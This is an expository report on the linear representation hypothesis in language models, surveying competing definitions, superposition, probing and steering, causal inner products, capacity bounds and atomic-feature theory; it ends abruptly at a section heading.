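# The linear representation hypothesis in language models, and what storing tokens by magnitude means for it

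## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks store concepts as directions in the space of their internal activity, and that they hold several concepts at once by adding the corresponding vectors together. It mainly concerns language models, which are programs that continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute and how, rely on the hypothesis constantly, and many of their tools make sense only if some version of it is true. It is harder to say which version, because the phrase has covered at least half a dozen distinct claims since 2022, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

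### Activations, features and directions

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them step by step, alternating between linear maps (multiplication by a matrix of learned weights, plus a constant) and simple non-linear functions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls each output coordinate of such a map a neuron and its value on a given input its activation, and says that d neurons have a d-dimensional activation space. This report also uses "activation" for the whole list that a network holds at one point of its computation, treated as a vector. In a modern language model this vector has thousands of entries.

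Most language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token of the text. Each layer reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. A final linear map turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. A recurrent network instead reads the tokens in order and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, which it rewrites after each token. Everything it retains about the sequence has to fit into that one vector.

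A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a sentence is a question, that its tone is positive, or that its third token is "cat". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which gave the hypothesis its current form, considers three more precise definitions but doesn't commit to any of them. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so "cat plus car" qualifies as much as "cat" does. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any chemistry a protein-folding model may have found that nobody has understood yet. The third, which the paper was written with in mind, defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper concedes that this is slightly circular. Without a precise definition of a feature, the claim that all features are directions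 is also imprecise.

A direction is a vector with its length ignored. The coordinate axes, which correspond to single neurons, are directions too, but they need not be the ones that matter. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible linear map to a model's word vectors and undoing it in the weights that follow would produce an identical model with completely different coordinates. They say the same holds for the residual stream. Where a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, as in a transformer's feed-forward layers, the axes are special and features may line up with them, though often they do not.

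### From word vectors to a hypothesis

The idea is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues examined the word vectors that a recurrent language model had learned, and found that certain differences between paired words were roughly constant from pair to pair. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". Adding a single fixed vector seemed to lead from a male term to its female counterpart.

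The regularity was less consistent than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes how GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, performed on analogy tests. Each question has the form "a is to b as c is to what?", and GloVe's answer is the word whose vector is closest in angle to b − a + c. GloVe got 75 per cent of the questions right on the earlier tests, but less than 30 per cent on BATS, a larger collection of analogies from 2016. Some relations between words appear as constant offsets and others do not, so the score depends on which relations the test includes.

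A 1976 psychology paper used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" for the idea that people arrange numerical samples along a mental number line. The phrase's current use began with *Toy Models of Superposition*. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar in December 2025 and found two papers from 2022 that used the term, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025.

### The definition of 2022

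Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. To each feature i belongs a vector Wᵢ. If the features have the values x₁, x₂ and so on for a given input, the activation is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … = Σ xᵢWᵢ

Suppose activation space has two dimensions, and W is (1, 0) for "about cats" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", both vectors of length 1. A text that has a lot to do with cats (value 2) and is mildly happy (value 1) then has the activation 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Subtracting the "happy" term leaves (2, 0). Each term's direction identifies the feature, and its length gives the feature's strength.

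The hypothesis requires only that the map from a feature's value to the activation be linear. The network may need many non-linear steps to compute the value itself, such as whether a text is cheerful, which is a complicated function of its words. What counts as linear also depends on what one takes the features to be, as the same paper notes.

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d orthogonal feature vectors, which is too few for everything a language model appears to represent. However, the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. Using these directions to store more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of the others.

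*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions form a regular pentagon. If the first two features, which are neighbours, both have the value 1, the dot products of the resulting activation with the five directions are 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5. A ReLU, the common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then leaves only the two active features, though at 1.31 instead of 1. If the first and third features are active instead, their sum points along the second direction. The highest reading then belongs to a feature that is absent, and no decoder could distinguish this activation from the second feature alone at strength 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained support this. With five features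 that were often active, a two-dimensional network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon.

### Storing a feature and reading it

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on activations from labelled examples to recover some property of the input, such as whether a text is a question. If the probe succeeds on new examples, a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to extract the property.

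A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a running model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to make one is to average the activations on texts that have a property, do the same for texts that lack it, and take the difference between the two averages.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to express activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. People then look at which texts activate a given direction and try to name it.

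These methods do not all depend on the same claim. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish two claims that earlier work tended to treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation h is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h differs from the feature's true value xᵢ by less than some tolerance ε. Steering assumes linear representation, and probing assumes linear accessibility. The usual sparse autoencoder assumes both, because it encodes and decodes linearly apart from a simple cut-off.

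In the cat example, the activation was (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the cat vector (1, 0) is 2.6, which overstates the true value of 2 because the happy vector has a positive component along the cat vector. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is orthogonal to the happy vector and gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 exactly. The best vector for reading a feature may therefore not be the vector that writes it, which is why the distinction is needed. Garg and colleagues prove that the difference can be extreme by constructing cases in which a feature's representation vector and probe vector are nearly orthogonal, but linear probes still recover every feature to within the tolerance. This cannot happen if all these vectors have length close to 1. Treating a successful probe's weights as the model's representation of a concept relies on an assumption of that sort.

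A feature can also have a linear representation without being linearly accessible. Suppose a single number h = x₁ − x₂ encodes two features that are never negative and seldom active together. This fits the 2022 definition, with W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1. A ReLU recovers x₁ as the positive part of h and x₂ as the positive part of −h, and errs only when both features are active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that, for two features in one dimension, the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained however sparse the features are, while the ReLU's error vanishes as they become sparser. When there are many features and k of them may be active at once, an unrestricted decoder needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k. Garg and colleagues show that a linear decoder needs a number that grows nearly as k².

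A feature can be "linearly readable" in a looser or a stricter sense. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) contrasts features whose positive and negative examples can be separated by a hyperplane with features whose value can be approximated by a linear readout. A perfect classifier score shows only that a feature is readable in the looser sense, and a feature that is merely separable may still be hard for the rest of the network to use.

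### One-dimensional, or mathematically linear

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, revisited its definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) after the discovery of features that fill more than a line, such as the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week. He had come to think that the definition conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, so that all the values of a feature lie on a single line. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah kept only the second claim as the meaning of "linear representation".

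Mathematical linearity then consists of two properties:

- *Composition as addition.* If several features are present together, the activation is the sum of the vectors that each would contribute by itself.
- *Intensity as scaling.* If a feature is present more strongly, it contributes the same vector multiplied by a larger number.

If r(f) and r(g) are the vectors for two features at strength 1, then the vector for f at strength α together with g at strength β is αr(f) + βr(g). The hypothesis still holds if all activations share a constant offset.

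Multi-dimensional features, whose values fill a plane or a larger subspace, can have both properties. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle, each day has its own ray from the origin. Moving outwards along Tuesday's ray makes "Tuesday" stronger, and moving to another ray changes the day. Each ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, so a probe or steering vector for Tuesday alone would still work.

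Scaling is the more restrictive of the two properties because it requires a vector's length to represent only intensity. A network that used length for something else would violate it, even if every token had its own direction. In a magnitude code, for example, length represents a token's position in the sequence. Olah considered such violations much more serious than multi-dimensional features. He thought interpretability methods could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but that without mathematical linearity, researchers would have to reconsider even how to think about a network's weights.

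Olah was undecided about adding a third condition, that a feature's intensity be "almost linearly readable", meaning linearly accessible up to some noise. For well-separated one-dimensional features, this follows from the other conditions. On a continuous curve, neighbouring points have nearly parallel vectors, so the condition may have to be assumed separately. Olah added that he was not at all confident that any of these definitions would last.

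### All features, or some

Lewis Smith distinguished strong and weak versions of the hypothesis in 2024, and Lee and colleagues restate them as claims about a given representation space. The strong version is that linear directions represent *all* the features that a neural network uses, and the weak version is that they represent *some* of them.

A researcher can build a detector for one property as long as the model represents that property linearly. But vouching for a model by checking a complete catalogue of its directions requires the strong hypothesis, which no number of successful examples can establish.

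One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and Lee and colleagues hold that the literature already contains several, including the circular features and the magnitude code. Whether these count as counterexamples depends on what "linear" means. The circular features refute the strong hypothesis if a feature must lie on a single line, but not necessarily under Olah's revised definition, because they can still add and scale. The magnitude code is harder to reconcile with that definition because it violates scaling.

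Kiho Park and colleagues proposed another version in 2024, which starts from pairs of counterfactual alternatives, such as "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues summarize it in three parts: the differences within all pairs for a concept lie in one subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a steering vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable inner product, the rule that fixes lengths and angles in the space, unifies the three parts. Their proof covers only the last layer, from which the model computes its scores for the next token. It also requires concepts that come in pairs, which excludes concepts with no natural opposite, such as "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge".

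### Decodable, or used

A feature can be decodable even if the model doesn't use it. For example, if one component of the residual stream records a text's language but no later weight reads from that component, a probe will find the language with perfect accuracy, but erasing the component won't change the model's output.

Lee and colleagues divide claims about linear representation into claims of *formation*, about how inputs produce activations, and claims of *use*, about how activations produce outputs. They say the literature often conflates the two. Probes provide evidence only about formation. Showing use requires changing the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Shi and colleagues similarly rank evidence on a scale from a feature's mere presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe ranks near the bottom,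 while a claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring what the model then does. They add that the network may not use a feature, even if people can describe it well in words.

### A hypothesis that cannot fail

One confirmed example is enough to make the weak hypothesis true. Counterexamples can't refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues object mainly to this, citing Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific hypothesis be open to refutation. They also find that most papers that mention the linear representation hypothesis mean the weak version, and that many mention it only to justify a linear method.

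Confirming the hypothesis for one feature shows little about whether it holds for the next, even when the two share a name. For gender, one study tested whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", and another tested for gender bias in sentences about a nurse. Newer models also replace the ones studied, which makes evidence harder to accumulate than in physics, where the object of study stays the same.

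Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should specify a model M, a location l inside it, a feature f and a distribution D of inputs. h(x) is the activation at l on input x, and y(x) is the feature's true value. Their definition has two parts.

*Formation.* The feature has a linear representation at l in M over D if and only if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

E[ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

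where E is the average over inputs x drawn from D, ℓ is a loss that measures the error of the readout, and ε is the tolerance.

The model *causally uses* such a representation over D if a specified intervention on h(x) produces the corresponding counterfactual change in the model's output.

For instance, let M be a particular model, l its fifteenth layer at the last token, f the distinction between favourable and unfavourable, and D a collection of film reviews. Let ℓ count mistakes and let ε be 0.05. The first part is then the claim that some linear classifier gets at least 95 per cent of the reviews right. This claim could turn out to be false, and it implies nothing about layer 20 or about restaurant reviews.

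This is a real gain, but whether a network satisfies the definition now depends heavily on the choice of D and ε. If 95 per cent of the reviews are favourable, a classifier with W = 0 that always answers "favourable" satisfies the definition without using the activation. The definition also favours one earlier version of the hypothesis over the others, because its first part requires a form of linear accessibility but not addition or scaling. The code h = x₁ − x₂ is perfectly linear by the 2022 standard, but it fails this definition when the loss is the squared error and the tolerance is less than half a feature's variance. Conversely, a network might satisfy the definition by keeping one property readable by a weighted sum while storing everything else non-additively. The definition makes clear what a probing experiment has established, but other tests are needed to determine whether activations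 as a whole are sums of features.

Another way to answer the charge of unfalsifiability is to make the general claim strong enough to have testable consequences. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) postulate that every activation of a model is exactly a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by a non-negative strength, with at most K strengths nonzero on any input. They also require that no combination of up to 2K feature vectors come close to cancelling out, which excludes collisions like the one in the pentagon. They prove that this decomposition is essentially unique if the inputs are varied enough. No other list of directions that meets the same conditions can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per input, and a shorter list must use at least twice as many features for some inputs.

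If these "atomic" features exist, small sparse autoencoders should find the most common ones, and larger autoencoders should find them again. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which condense a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders with some 4,000 directions had matches in every larger one, up to 131,072 directions. The overlap between autoencoders trained on different kinds of text was 26 to 59 per cent, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity. These results support the theory, especially because many researchers had expected such features to be unstable. The evidence is indirect, though, because the matches alone do not rule out other causes, and about 30 per cent of the small autoencoders' features did not have matches in every larger one.

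### One word for several objects

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, direct their criticism at the word "linear" itself. In their view it names a family of claims, whose members place features in different kinds of mathematical object. The difference comes to light when one changes coordinates. Replace every activation h by Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjust the weights that follow so that the network still computes the same outputs. Then:

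- a displacement v, such as a steering vector or the offset from "man" to "woman", becomes Av;
- a readout w, such as the weights of a probe, becomes A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w), since only so does its dot product with the activation stay the same;
- in a sum Σ xᵢWᵢ each vector Wᵢ becomes AWᵢ, while the strengths xᵢ do not change;
- a subspace, such as the plane of a circular feature, becomes another subspace of the same dimension.

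If A doubles the first coordinate in the earlier cat example, the activation (2.6, 0.8) becomes (5.2, 0.8) and the cat vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0). The probe (1, −0.75) has to become (0.5, −0.75) to keep its output at 2. Transforming it like a displacement, into (2, −0.75), would give 9.8. The cosine of the angle between the cat vector and its probe drops from 0.8 to 0.55, although the network computes the same thing as before.

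Probe weights and steering vectors are thus different kinds of object, although both are stored as lists of d numbers. Researchers routinely compare them by angle or use one in place of the other. This is valid once an inner product is fixed, but linearity alone does not supply one. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by how much they assume. Every invertible change of coordinates preserves the dimension of a subspace. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles, and of these, uniform rescaling does not preserve lengths.

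Yao and colleagues' leading example is a well-known experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues on refusal, the behaviour in which a chat model declines a request. Arditi and colleagues estimated one vector and added it to activations without rescaling it, so its length affected the result. They also used the vector to remove the activations' component along its line, an operation that doesn't depend on length. Both interventions worked, and they presented them together as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues find no fault with either operation, but they object that the two results concern different kinds of object and that the joint conclusion is stronger than either result supports.

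One reply is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles and lengths in it are facts about the actual model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but ask anyone who generalises from such facts to show first that they are stable across training runs. The criticism also matters more in some parts of the model than in others. In the attention mechanism, a transformer compares query vectors with key vectors by their dot product. Transforming the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the output unchanged, so angles among keys are not properties of the function the model computes. This operation does not change the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

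The versions differ most plainly in what would count against them.

| Version | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Features as directions, Elhage and colleagues | A feature whose values need more than one line, or features whose joint activation is not the sum of their separate contributions |
| Olah's mathematical linearity | A failure of addition, or a feature whose meaning changes when its vector becomes longer or shorter; a circle alone is not enough |
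| Strong hypothesis | A single feature that the network uses and does not represent linearly |
| Weak hypothesis | In practice none, since one success confirms it for good |
| Linear accessibility, Garg and colleagues | A feature that every linear readout misses by more than ε, even if a non-linear one recovers it |
| Park's version for counterfactual pairs | Pairs for one concept whose differences share no subspace, or a concept that resists either linear measurement or steering |
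| Formation, Lee and colleagues | For the named model, location, feature and data, no linear map with an average loss of ε or less |
| Use, Lee and colleagues | An intervention on the representation that fails to change the output in the corresponding way |
| Atomic features, Peng and colleagues | Common features that small sparse autoencoders find and suitably trained larger ones lose for good |

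## Theoretical reasons to expect linear encoding, and their limits

The definitions of linear representation don't explain why a trained network would have one. Nobody designs a language model's activations; they result from training the model to predict the next token. The best-known explanations start from the last step of that prediction, in which the model turns a vector into probabilities. Others start from how training changes the weights, or from how each layer uses the output of the one before it.

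### From probabilities to directions

Write λ(x) for the last-layer activation after the model has read the text x. The final linear map holds one vector γ(y) for every word y (treating tokens as whole words), and the word's score is the dot product λ(x)·γ(y). The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

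where the sum runs over all words y′. "Queen" and "king" have the same denominator, so dividing one probability by the other removes it. Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of the pair:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference on the right is a fixed vector, δ. Its dot product with the activation gives the log-odds of the two words for any text, so δ is a perfect linear probe for which one the model assigns the higher probability.

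Adding a vector v to the activation changes the log-odds by v·δ, whatever the text. If v·δ is 1.1, roughly the natural logarithm of 3, the odds of "queen" against "king" triple. Where "queen" had 10 per cent of the two words' combined probability, it now has 25 per cent, and where it had 50 per cent, it now has 75.

Conversely, if the differences between word vectors span the whole space, a constant shift in log-odds implies a constant shift in activation. Suppose that replacing "he" with "she" shifts the log-odds of each pair of words by an amount that depends on the pair but not on the text. If the replacement moves one text's activation by v₁ and another's by v₂, then (v₁ − v₂)·δ = 0 for every pair, where δ is the difference between the pair's word vectors. Since these differences span the space, v₁ and v₂ must be equal.

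This is only algebra, so it holds just as well for "toaster" and "Tuesday", or for a network with random weights. It gives no reason why the difference between "king" and "queen" should be related to the difference between "man" and "woman", as a gender direction would require.

### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, work out what follows if the pairs do share a direction. They treat a concept as something that can change in the output while everything else stays the same, and specify it by counterfactual pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" for gender. The concept W has a direction γ_W among the word vectors if the differences within all its pairs are positive multiples of γ_W. Substituting this into the equation above gives log-odds of α λ(x)·γ_W,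 where α is positive and depends on the pair, so the same readout, λ(x)·γ_W, works for every pair. Unlike a trained probe, this readout doesn't reflect accidental correlations. For example, if French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French might also partly detect maleness, but γ_W would not.

Steering requires a second vector, λ_W, which lies in the space of activations. Park and colleagues define it using pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," that change the odds for gender but leave other concepts alone. They call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They prove that λ_W·γ_W is positive and that λ_W·γ_Z is zero for any concept Z separable from W. Adding λ_W to an activation therefore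 raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king".

Suitable pairs of texts are hard to find, but pairs of words are easy to find, so it would help to compute λ_W from γ_W. The right inner product makes this possible. Training doesn't determine which one to use, because the training objective depends only on the products λ(x)·γ(y), which stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates, as the previous section explained. Park and colleagues therefore add the requirement that separable concepts be orthogonal. They call an inner product that meets it causal, and prove that it converts each concept's γ_W into its λ_W.

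To estimate it, they assume that two separable concepts are uncorrelated across a vocabulary from which one draws words at random. Learning that a word is French, for instance, shows little about whether it refers to a man. This leads to the formula

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The formula amounts to whitening, a change of coordinates after which the word vectors vary equally in all directions. The assumption leaves d scale factors undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they have no principle for choosing otherwise.

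They tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. For each counterfactual pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the held-out pair aligned with it. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned substantially better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. They also steered the model's output. After "Long live the", adding increasing multiples of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

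The theorems connect reading and steering if a concept has a shared direction, but experiments must determine whether it has one. They also assume that the output word reveals the concept's value, and that there are enough separable concepts to form a basis of the space. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that no pair of words defines truthfulness, and that a single pair may stand for several concepts. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in gender but are also neighbouring playing cards. If a model has more than d mutually separable concepts, their directions cannot all be exactly orthogonal.

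### Near-orthogonality without meaning

Most of the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online post by Golechha and co-authors, argues that this is weak confirmation because almost anything would pass the test. Its experiments concern a follow-up paper by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and predicts that certain vectors in a hierarchy are orthogonal.

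Golechha and co-authors ran the follow-up's code on material that should have failed. Words for joy should score negatively on an axis for sadness, but they scattered around zero. Invented categories of unrelated objects, including one with "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", showed the same right angles as animals and mammals. Real categories also showed these right angles when random numbers replaced the model's trained word vectors.

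The first reason the post gives is that whitening pushes the word vectors as close to mutual orthogonality as the space allows. If there were at least as many dimensions as words, it could make them exactly orthogonal, and any consistent scheme of categories would satisfy the predicted relations, even one that divided the letters a to f into "bleggs" and "rubes". Real vocabularies have more words than the space has dimensions, but the second reason is that random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal anyway. The cosine between two of them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, so small inner products are evidence of structure only if they are clearly smaller than this. A reader also commented on the post that the animal axis in the original figure was an average that already included the mammals, so the mammals would land in the predicted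 quadrant regardless.

These objections leave the 2023 paper's main result standing, because the paper used random word pairs as a baseline and they did worse. Its map of inner products also contains structure that random vectors would lack. Concepts about verb forms overlap with each other, as do the four pairs of languages. The objections do undermine the inference that orthogonal concepts are separable. The definition never supported that inference, because it requires separable concepts to be orthogonal but allows inseparable ones to be orthogonal too. This matters for current work because *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product to study how a model keeps its languages apart.

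### What training might add

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, use a simplified account of language to derive why "king" and "queen" should differ in the same direction as "man" and "woman". In this account, m concepts, each either on or off, underlie every text and every word. A text settles some of them and leaves the rest open, so "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. Each word corresponds to exactly one setting of all m concepts.

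Jiang and colleagues' first result also uses log-odds. Suppose that in every text that leaves gender open, the model assigns the same log-odds to "queen" against "king" as to "woman" against "man". If δ₁ and δ₂ are the corresponding differences between word vectors, then λ(x)·(δ₁ − δ₂) = 0 for all these texts, so δ₁ and δ₂ can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these activations λ(x). The equal log-odds condition holds if all concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for language.

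Their second result relies on gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network by repeatedly nudging its weights in whatever direction reduces the error fastest. Consider a text that settles only that the next word is female, with activation f₁, and one that settles only that it is male, with activation f₀. In the simplified picture "king" has probability zero after the first text. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training can always reduce the error a little further by making the word vectors longer. For a pair with difference δ, the loss is

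exp(−δ·f₁) + exp(δ·f₀)

Earlier work on such losses had shown that, under gradient descent, δ grows without limit while its direction approaches the one that separates the two cases by the widest margin. That direction depends only on f₁ and f₀, which are the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", so the differences within all gender pairs become parallel. If training also updates the activations, and all the vectors involved start out mutually orthogonal and equally long, the difference f₁ − f₀ turns towards the same direction.

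This alignment would explain why ordinary angles in LLaMA-2 are often meaningful even though the training objective doesn't determine an inner product. In this account, gradient descent favours one coordinate system among the many that would give equally good predictions.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for one concept had average cosines of at least 0.97 with each other. For LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues averaged the differences between activations for the same passages in French and Spanish, and compared the result with the directions for all 27 word concepts. The French–Spanish direction was among the closest, but the cosines were far lower than in the simulations.

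The theorem about gradient descent is far from describing a real model. It covers only the part of the training problem with texts that settle a single concept. It also gives every text a freely adjustable vector, with no transformer between the text and its activation. Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage because linearity then doesn't depend on the architecture, but it also means the proof doesn't show which vectors a transformer can produce. The argument also relies mostly on impossible continuations, and ordinary text rarely excludes a word altogether. Where the true odds are finite, training has a finite target, and the widest-margin argument no longer determines the direction.

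*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes an "all-or-none" theorem that bears on how far linearity depends on the particular network. It considers models that give identical probabilities for every text and shows that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties each hold in all such models or in none. Retraining a model would then preserve such a property as long as the predictions stayed exactly the same. But the theorem doesn't determine whether the models have a given property, and separately trained models never agree exactly.

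### The last layer and the layers before it

The softmax arguments all concern the input vector to the final map. Probing experiments often find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, so the best-developed theory covers a different part of the model from much of the evidence.

The residual stream narrows the gap slightly, because a vector that a middle layer adds to it reaches the end unless later layers cancel it. The vector then shifts the log-odds as described above. But later layers also read the vector and transform it non-linearly, so its effect through them could differ from text to text. A middle layer could also hold information in a form that only later layers can decode.

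*Toy Models of Superposition* gives a more general argument. Nearly every layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so each of its neurons first computes a weighted sum. If a feature has its own direction, a neuron can select it in a single step, while a feature in a more complicated form would take additional layers to decode. This applies throughout the network, so training tends to favor linear codes. But the argument shows only that linear codes are easier to read. A network with extra layers available for decoding may use another code, particularly if a linear one would take up too many dimensions.

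### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues calculate how much space it takes. Suppose there are m features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most k are nonzero on any input, and that activations are sums of feature vectors. How many dimensions d does the network need so that every feature can be read to within an error of ε? With an arbitrary decoder, a number of the order of

k log(m/k)

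is enough, by a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder looks for the combination of features that reproduces the activation with the smallest total strength, and finds the right one exactly. With linear readouts, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of the order of

k² log m

is enough, and that at least the order of

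(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

is necessary, provided m is greater than 5k³/ε². The constants in both linear bounds depend on ε. Apart from logarithms, this is the gap between k and k² that the previous section mentioned.

The sufficient number comes from a simple construction. Give every feature a random vector with entries ±1/√d, which has length 1, and use the same vector to read it. Each other active feature disturbs the reading by at most μ, the largest dot product between two of the vectors. The total disturbance from k features is less than ε if μ is at most ε/k. The chance that some pair of random vectors exceeds μ is smaller than m² exp(−dμ²/2), so a suitable set of vectors must exist whenever this expression is at most 1. Solving for m gives a guaranteed capacity of

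m = exp(dε² / 4k²)

A layer can store "exponentially many" features in the sense that the exponent grows in proportion to d when k and ε are fixed. But the guaranteed number of features falls sharply as k rises. With 4,096 dimensions and an error below one half, which is enough to tell whether an on-or-off feature is on, the formula guarantees over two trillion features if at most three are active at once, about nine million for four, and 28,000 for five. For six, it guarantees only about 1,200, fewer than the 4,096 that would fit if each had its own axis.

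These guarantees cover the worst case, in which all the disturbances add up in the same direction. For a random combination of features, they partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √(k/d), or 0.16 for a hundred active features in 4,096 dimensions. A real model might therefore need far fewer dimensions if it can tolerate occasional errors.

To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues put the dot products of all m probe vectors with all m feature vectors in a table. Readouts work if the diagonal entries are near 1 and the others are small. A table built from d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d, and a low-rank table with large diagonal entries must have some large entries elsewhere. The same holds for every large enough subset of the features, so interfering pairs are common, and some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of these push its output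 in the same direction. Switching on those k while the probe's own feature is absent produces a false positive.

Adding a constant and a ReLU to each readout doesn't improve the rate, because a function that never decreases as the weighted sum increases can only apply a threshold to it. A ReLU can still help with a particular code, like the two features in one dimension from the previous section, but the number of dimensions needed grows with k in much the same way. To approach the smaller bound, a network needs a decoder in which readouts for different features depend on each other.

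The capacity results answer the objection to the linear representation hypothesis that activations have too few dimensions to hold the concepts a language model needs. They don't show that training finds a way to fit those concepts in. The next layer also can't use all the features at once, because a layer with d₂ neurons computes only d₂ weighted sums. Both bounds also assume that activations are sums of feature vectors, and Garg and colleagues leave open when linear readouts would work on a code that isn't additive. Large models usually have plenty of room for features, but counting dimensions becomes informative in very small networks, such as the recurrent ones in a later section.

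### If features are atoms

Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features also assumes linearity, since it postulates that activations are exact sparse sums. They connect the theory to experiments through a theorem about sparse autoencoders that are too small to list every feature. Such an autoencoder could save space with a single direction for "pavement with tree" if every tree in the data stood beside a pavement. Once trees also occur alone, though, the blend needs a correction term, and separate directions take up no more space. Peng and colleagues prove that an autoencoder with m directions and close to the best possible error recovers every feature whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The proof requires that no two features always occur together and that the autoencoder allow the right number of active features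 per input.

The theorem guarantees far less than the 70 per cent of features that persisted from autoencoders of size 4,096 into all the larger ones. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls off as 1/i², the guaranteed number grows only like the square root of m, so for m = 4,096 it is 64 times an unknown constant. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the prediction, but the theory doesn't yet explain the 70 per cent figure.

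Earlier studies had found that broad features "split" in larger autoencoders. For example, a feature for words that begin with "a" gives way to separate ones for "ab", "ap" and so on. A third, more surprising prediction is that the broad feature, if it is an atom, should return once the autoencoder is large enough. Peng and colleagues found such a case. The feature for an initial "a" responded to 96 per cent of the examples with "ab" in an autoencoder of 512 directions, 24 per cent in one of 2,048, and 95 per cent in one of 131,072. However, the dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active features per input as the largest. The splitting may thus result mainly from too strict a limit on active features, and the feature's return is weaker evidence for atoms than it first appears.

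Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models. The largest autoencoders for the two had about 11,000 features whose activity correlated at 0.7 or more across texts, including features for trade tariffs and for comments in computer code. Shared training data could explain some of this agreement, but arbitrary blends would be unlikely to recur so often. They suggest trying these tests next on the residual stream of a language model.

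## Evidence from reading activations

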